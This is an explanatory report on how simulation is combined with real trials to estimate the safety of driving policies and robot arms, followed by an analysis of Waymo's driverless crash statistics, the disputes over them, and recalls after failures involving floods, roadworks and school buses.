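Luo and colleagues first tested control variates without any real driving. In nuPlan, they used closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic in place of real tests, and predicted its results with open-loop simulation, which takes less computation. At junctions, 565 pairs of closed-loop and open-loop runs, plus 1,320 extra open-loop runs, reduced the variance by up to 22%. In scenes near long vehicles, the correlation between the two simulations for average displacement error was 0.79, and 350 pairs gave as narrow an interval as 715 closed-loop runs alone. At junctions, the correlation was only 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second, a measure closer to safety.

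To raise low correlations, Luo and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call a metric correlator function. It predicts the expensive score from several cheap scores and a description of the scene, and its prediction replaces $G$. This increased the largest reduction at junctions from 22% to 35%. But pairs used to train the network cannot also go into the estimate, so the higher correlation has to make up for the lost pairs. Their condition for this compares only the terms in brackets and leaves out the smaller $n$ outside them. Training on other kinds of scene avoids the loss, and in their tests it still raised the correlation.

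The second experiment used real drives by an end-to-end driving policy. A simulator reconstructed each scene, replayed two seconds of the log and then let the same policy drive for eight. The junction test used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulations. Real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 real trials alone. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 70%.

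At that correlation, the number of simulations was the main limit. Unlimited simulation would have made each junction pair worth about 100 real trials instead of six. But the conditions were favourable, because a simulated car that starts where the real one did and runs the same policy for eight seconds probably stays close to the recorded path. The study's other driving measure was distance from the lane's centre, so neither measure counted crashes.

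The third experiment was much less successful. A four-legged robot had two seconds to match a commanded velocity, and its score was the average error from that command. Across 200 pairs, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of only 0.07. A network that also received the commanded velocity raised this to 0.62, but with 40 or 50 pairs set aside to train it, the variance fell by only about 6%.

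Luo and colleagues say that this improvement would otherwise have required 38% more real tests. Their figure comes from comparing 200 real trials with the 145 pairs needed under the formula at a correlation of 0.62. It seems to leave out the 50 pairs used for training, which would bring the total to 195. A 6% fall in variance is equivalent to running only about 6% more tests. Much of the network's predictive power may also come from the commanded velocity rather than the simulator.

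### SureSim on robot arms

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it in a simulated copy of the workspace. They evaluated two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested whether it could do the same with other objects. The second, a general-purpose policy called $\pi_0$, had received further training on seven objects. Attempts could earn partial credit, such as half a point for grasping the object.

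They repeatedly drew 60 pairs at random from their real results, added up to 700 extra simulations for the tomato policy and about 2,100 for $\pi_0$, and calculated 90% intervals. They then counted how many real trials would give an equally narrow interval without any simulations.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
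|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the reality gap made simulation useless. The differences between simulated and real scores varied more than the real scores did, so correcting the simulator added more uncertainty than the simulations removed. The policy, robot and simulator were the same as in the row above, but the hardest starting position was left out. Without it, $\pi_0$ almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining failures.

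For the tomato policy, SureSim's confidence interval was 14% narrower than the interval from real trials alone, which is equivalent to saving about a quarter of the trials. The differences between paired real and simulated scores had about half the variance of the real scores, which suggests a possible saving of nearly half. The actual saving was smaller because SureSim guarantees its confidence level for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits. Its interval therefore has to allow for differences as extreme as −1 or 1, even if the pairs contain none.

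Sim2Val's intervals have no such guarantee, because they rely on a variance estimated from the pairs. With few pairs, that estimate can be too low. Badithela and colleagues tested Sim2Val on artificial data with 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97. At some confidence levels, its intervals missed the true average more often than they should have, and the problem got worse as the number of simulations grew.

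### Three sets of twenty pairs

Xu and colleagues include a combined estimate in MetaFine, their set of tests for fine manipulation. They scanned a real workspace with a phone, reconstructed it with Gaussian splatting and had two policies grasp a block shaped like the letter E. Each policy had three sets of 20 real-simulated pairs and 1,000 extra simulations. A further 300 real runs served as the reference.

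| Policy | Reference | Real trials alone, by set | Combined estimate, by set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| $\pi_0$ | 60% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes small real tests much more stable. The combined estimates do vary less, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 11.5 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 2.9 instead of 5.8 for $\pi_0$.

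The paired trials from Xu and colleagues give reason to doubt that this would happen again. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs, with a correlation of 0.32. The differences between them had a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. For $\pi_0$, the correlation was 0.48 and the corresponding variances were 0.25 and 0.24. The plain estimator they use should therefore vary slightly more than an estimate from 20 real trials alone, with a standard deviation of about 11 to 13 percentage points.

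If the trials were independent, three sets would agree as closely as these did about 4% of the time for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 6% for $\pi_0$. The simulator may therefore have captured some difference in difficulty between the sets, but three sets are too few to tell. Even with the best weight $\beta$, these correlations would make 20 pairs only as informative as about 22 and 26 real trials.

### What the correction assumes

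The pairs have to be a random sample of the conditions in which the machine will operate. Suppose a simulator overstates the success rate by 5 percentage points in easy cases, which make up 80% of real use, and by 30 points in hard ones. Its average error is then 10 points. If engineers pair only easy cases because those are quicker to set up, they will subtract only 5 points, and the estimate will be 5 points too high. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often deliberately collect data from unusual or safety-critical situations, and suggest reweighting the data by importance sampling.

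The extra simulations have to come from the same distribution as the pairs. SureSim's experiments met this condition only roughly, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists and the extra objects came from a separate library. With four starting positions, $\pi_0$'s average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The formula corrects for this gap as if the paired cases were unusually easy, which lowers the estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the gap comes from the choice of library instead, the estimate is nearly 0.05 too low for the objects the researchers wanted to cover.

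Each simulated copy should match its real case as closely as possible, because a poor match lowers the correlation between simulated and real results. Engineers also have to build the paired and extra simulations in the same way. If they adjust only the paired simulations until the results agree with reality, the correction will be too small for the extra ones.

Even a simulator with exactly the right success probabilities has limited value when real outcomes are partly random. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time from half of its starting positions and 50% of the time from the rest. A simulator with these probabilities, run once per case, would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the real outcomes. Averaging many simulated runs per case would raise the correlation to 0.44, and 100 pairs of real and simulated results would then be worth at most 124 real trials. Badithela and colleagues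 averaged 20 simulated runs around each real starting position for a similar reason.

The policy also has to stay fixed. Suppose a simulator overstates an old policy's success by 12 points because its friction is too high. If a new policy grips harder, the simulator may overstate its success by only 3 points, so subtracting the old 12-point correction would make the estimate 9 points too low.

### Using data without pairs

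*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for matched simulations by training a network to predict real scores from whatever data are available, such as logs of earlier policies, drives in other cities or unmatched simulations. The network's average error on real trials of the current policy is then the correction. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. Old data can improve the predictions, but the correction still needs new real trials from the conditions of use, and the network must not have trained on them.

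Chen and Weng need no pairs because they treat the estimate as a series of bets. To test whether the true success rate could be 60%, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each real trial, it bets on whether the score will be above or below 0.6, using a collection of simulators to choose the side and size of the bet. If the true rate is 60%, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The program rejects 60% if its money reaches 20 units. It does the same for every other possible rate, and the rates it has not rejected form a 95% interval.

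A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid. With 30 or fewer real trials, the intervals were about a third narrower than those of rival methods, though the comparison leaves out SureSim. In two of the robot experiments, the "simulators" were invented probability distributions rather than models of the robot. The improvement there came from better betting, so it is little evidence for the value of simulating a particular machine.

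### Rare crashes

All these methods estimate averages well only if the real trials contain enough of the outcome in question. Suppose 1,000 paired drives include no crash, real or simulated. Every difference is zero, so the correction is zero and the basic formula returns the simulator's crash rate. If that rate is 2 in 10 million, the estimate may look very precise, but by the $3/n$ rule, real crashes that the simulator misses could occur in up to 0.3% of drives, 15,000 times the simulated rate. A method with a valid guarantee would give a very wide interval instead.

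Even a high correlation between real and simulated crashes would leave too many miles to drive. When real and simulated crashes are equally rare, $r$ is roughly the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces in the same case. If a simulator reproduced nine in ten individual fatal crashes, unlimited extra simulated runs would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles only to about 1.7 billion paired miles.

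Luo and colleagues stress that developers also need to measure extreme outcomes and test known failures, but they leave measures of extreme risk to future work. *QuEst* (2025) extends prediction-assisted estimates to quantiles, such as the gap that only the closest 1% of merges fall below, but a hundred pairs would contain about one such merge.

Developers can learn more from paired simulated and real trials by staging dangerous situations on a track. In the earlier cut-in example, simulated cars crashed in 2% of dangerous cut-ins and real ones in 5%. A hundred staged pairs would include about five real crashes. If the true rate were 2%, five or more would occur only about 5% of the time. The developer would therefore have some evidence that the simulated crash rate is too low, but none about how often such cut-ins happen on the road.

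## What driverless operation has shown about earlier testing

Developers remove the human driver from a car once they judge, from simulations, recordings and supervised drives, that the car is safe enough without one. Driverless operation tests that judgement. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo because it publishes its driverless mileage, which few of its competitors do.

### Waymo's crash record

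Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 were in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
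| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its intervals in a chart but does not give their numerical values. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from its published percentages and differences, with the human rate taken as exact.

The human estimate uses police-reported crashes and traffic counts from the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Crash rates differ between districts, so Waymo weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. The estimate also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with a count of human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

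The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, compared with 169. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most front-to-rear crashes someone else runs into the Waymo car. Simulation is a poor guide to how often that happens, because the number of such crashes in AETHER depended heavily on whether the traffic could react.

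### Disputes over the comparison

Human drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash, but a federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including many trivial ones. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. It acknowledges that this national figure may not be accurate for the cities where it operates. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so it probably understates its advantage in those categories.

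In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided the correction by reading companies' reports of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The judgement is subjective, but it fits the companies' reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no.

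It is harder to compare Waymo's cars with humans driving on the same roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area and Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 76%. For all police-reportable crashes there, they found a reduction of only 35%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes.

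Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage in enough detail. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. In reply, Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits how far the result extends to other places, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the human estimate covers similar roads.

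Driverless crashes cause injuries less often partly because some of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from all reporting companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, because its airbags also deploy in empty cars.

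Waymo does not report deaths separately because even this mileage is too small to compare death rates reliably. Its argument about deaths still relies on simulation. It cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

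Waymo's staff wrote much of the research, and the company supplies its own mileage figures. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal records, and the study by Teoh and colleagues is independent except for the mileage. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, called an earlier set of Waymo's results convincing, according to Audacy. But companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. Recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them.

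For other companies, even this much checking is impossible without mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the lack of a common measure for safety claims. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warns that current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

The low crash rate is good evidence that Waymo's whole process worked in these cities, but it doesn't show how accurate the simulator was. The rate may be low partly because of remote staff, or because of a separate system on the car that, according to Waymo, checks every planned path before the car follows it. To test the simulator, Waymo would have to compare its real crash rate with a rate it had predicted from simulation before release.

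### Failures that testing did not prevent

A crash count also leaves out failures in which nothing gets hit. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Recalls supply some of the missing information. Waymo owns its cars, so no owner has to bring one in for a recall. The company changes the cars' software or the conditions in which they may drive.

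On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it kept them away from roads likely to flood, and it was still developing a final remedy.

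The car had detected the water, so the mistake was in how it responded. Waymo does not say in the filing whether it had tested flooded roads at such speeds. It may have had no such test, or the simulated water may have been shallow enough to cross, or the test may have counted slowing down as a pass. Flooded roads are difficult to simulate well because the danger depends on the water's depth, which the surface usually hides.

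Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, decided in June to recall 3,871 cars, and began returning to motorways on 25 June with new software. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries. Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison with human drivers, so a collision there would not have counted.

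Waymo says that in the May events its cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or may have given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Engineers could miss the second fault even if they tested roadworks and the other hazard well separately, because a car that handles each alone may still choose wrongly when both appear together. Waymo does not say whether it had simulated that combination. Scenes like those Ghosh and colleagues recovered from dashcams could supply the roadworks, but engineers would still have to add the second hazard.

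US drivers must generally stop when a school bus extends its stop arm. Northeastern University's *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta, and that Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis that December. The problem continued in Austin despite several attempts to fix it, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*.

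Waymo says it evaluates every new software version before release. If it did so here, its tests passed a version that then failed on the road. Of these recalls, this one provides the clearest evidence that a test result was wrong, although it isn't known whether the simulated buses were unrealistic or the tests covered too few situations.

One incident involved a human error that a test of the software alone would miss. On 12 January 2026, a car that had stopped for a bus in Austin asked a remote agent in Michigan a question. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. A simulation in which the remote agent always answers correctly would show the car waiting. A more complete test would have to account for how often agents are wrong and how much they can see.

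Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of them collided with a car in Las Vegas. The Zoox vehicle had predicted that the other car, which was coming out of a driveway, would pull out ahead of it, but the driver stopped. Simulation with reactive agents could expose this kind of prediction error if the agents sometimes stopped unexpectedly. In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that could cross the centre line near junctions. It is unclear whether Zoox had tested either situation before release.

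### Many cars making the same mistake

Most simulations test one car at a time, but the motorway failures came in groups. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake. Their miles therefore provide less independent evidence than the total suggests. If a fleet passes roadworks $n$ times, with $m$ passes at each site and a correlation $\rho$ between outcomes at the same site, the effective number of independent passes is

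$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 passes without a failure, ten at each of 100 sites. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those passes are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. The $3/n$ rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

Cars can also delay each other without being near each other. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights and left Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage caused a surge of these requests, and the answers came late. After the outage, Waymo planned a software update, according to a headline in EVMagz.

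A simple calculation shows why a test with one car would miss this. Suppose remote staff can answer 90 requests a minute and each car sends one for every four minutes it spends driving. A hundred cars send 25 requests a minute, and none waits long. Five hundred cars would send 125, more than the staff can answer, so cars queue until only 360 are moving and sending 90 requests a minute. The other 140 are stopped at any moment, each waiting about a minute and a half for an answer, and some of them block junctions. Every car behaves as designed, and the failure appears only when the fleet is large and the lights go out everywhere at once. A developer can simulate this with little computing power and no realistic images, but has to think of the situation first.

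### People changing their behaviour

People may also learn how robotaxis behave and take advantage of it. If the cars always stop for pedestrians, more people may step out in front of them. Suppose a new driving policy is half as likely to hit someone who steps out, but leads twice as many people to do so. The number of crashes would stay the same, but a simulator built on old recordings would show it falling by half.

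Crash data provide only indirect evidence about this. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes suggests that bolder crossing by pedestrians, if it happens, has not cancelled out the safety benefit so far. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, although they might be expected to misjudge a robotaxi's braking. The 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Jang found that in severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. That ratio would also fall if abrupt braking caused others to hit them more often, so it does not by itself show that automated cars rarely strike others.

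In the Austin incident, a passenger car behind the Waymo car also passed the school bus. Its driver may have copied the robotaxi, but six vehicles passed that bus in all, so the driver might well have passed it anyway. To measure how people adapt to robotaxis, researchers would need to film the same junctions before robotaxis arrive and again after people have got used to them. They would also need to film similar junctions elsewhere for comparison.

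### Trying new software on the road

Developers can run a new version of the software in the background while the old version drives the car. The new version receives live sensor data and plans a path, but its commands do not control the car. This is a good test of perception, because a pedestrian is there to detect whichever version is driving. As a test of driving, it is open-loop evaluation on new data, so it still cannot show what would have happened if the new version had been in control.

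Silent running is most useful for finding cases where two versions disagree. If they differ in some important way once every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives three million miles a week will produce 3,000 cases. Engineers then have to judge which version was right, and they need a simulator for most cases.

Staged expansion relies less on simulation. The developer starts with a few cars in a small area and adds cars, streets and conditions as the record grows. Waymo drove about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. The early stages limit how many people a bad policy can harm, but they provide little evidence about its crash rate. Waymo had no police-reportable crash in San Francisco in 2022, but by the $3/n$ rule that record was compatible with up to 43 crashes per million miles, about 17 times the human rate there. The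 decision to expand after such a year must rest mostly on other evidence, including simulation and results from other cities.

After the flood and the motorway incidents, Waymo first restricted where its cars could go. Such a restriction changes how often the cars encounter each situation but not how often the driving policy fails in it, so it can take effect the same day. It works only if the developer can predict where the situation will occur, which is easier for planned roadworks than for a burst water main.

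### Turning incidents into tests

When something goes wrong, engineers can rebuild the scene from the car's log and run the corrected software in it. They can also vary the scene, such as by changing the depth of water on the road or the position of traffic cones. These tests make the same fault less likely to return in a later version.

These tests still need reactive agents. If the corrected car stops for the flood on a 40 mph road, the outcome depends partly on whether the driver behind also stops. Few recordings show how drivers respond to a car that stops in the middle of a fast road.

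Waymo looks for such incidents with an AI system called the Critic, which reviews simulated driving and the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week. It checks for unsafe or illegal driving and for lesser faults such as uncomfortable braking. This gives Waymo far more material than crash reports do. But if the Critic fails to recognise that a lane is closed, it could approve the same mistake in simulation and on the road, so Waymo also needs reports from people outside the system, such as police, road crews and school districts.

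### What would a careful human have done?

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it described the crash, and NHTSA opened its own investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). EVMagz reports that Waymo, citing its peer-reviewed model, said a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo put its car's speed at impact below 6 mph.

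Such claims come from reference drivers like the ones Xiao and colleagues used. Waymo has used one called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". In June 2026 it presented another virtual human driver, ReD, which it likened to a behavioural crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). A reference driver sets a higher standard than average human crash rates, which include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. It also lets a developer learn something from a single crash, without waiting for millions of miles of driving.

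However, the answer can depend heavily on small assumptions. Suppose a driver travelling at 17 mph takes one second to react to a child stepping out, brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the child at 14 mph. Reacting 0.2 seconds sooner would cut the impact speed to about 9 mph, and starting at 15 mph with the original reaction time would cut it to about 8 mph. A careful person might well have slowed down outside a school before any child appeared, so a model that starts the human driver at the robotaxi's speed can leave out the most important thing that person would have done.

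The choice of reference driver can also change the result, as it did for Xiao and colleagues. Developers can check reaction times against recordings of real drivers in near-crashes, but they can only simulate what another driver would have done in Santa Monica, because no recording shows it.
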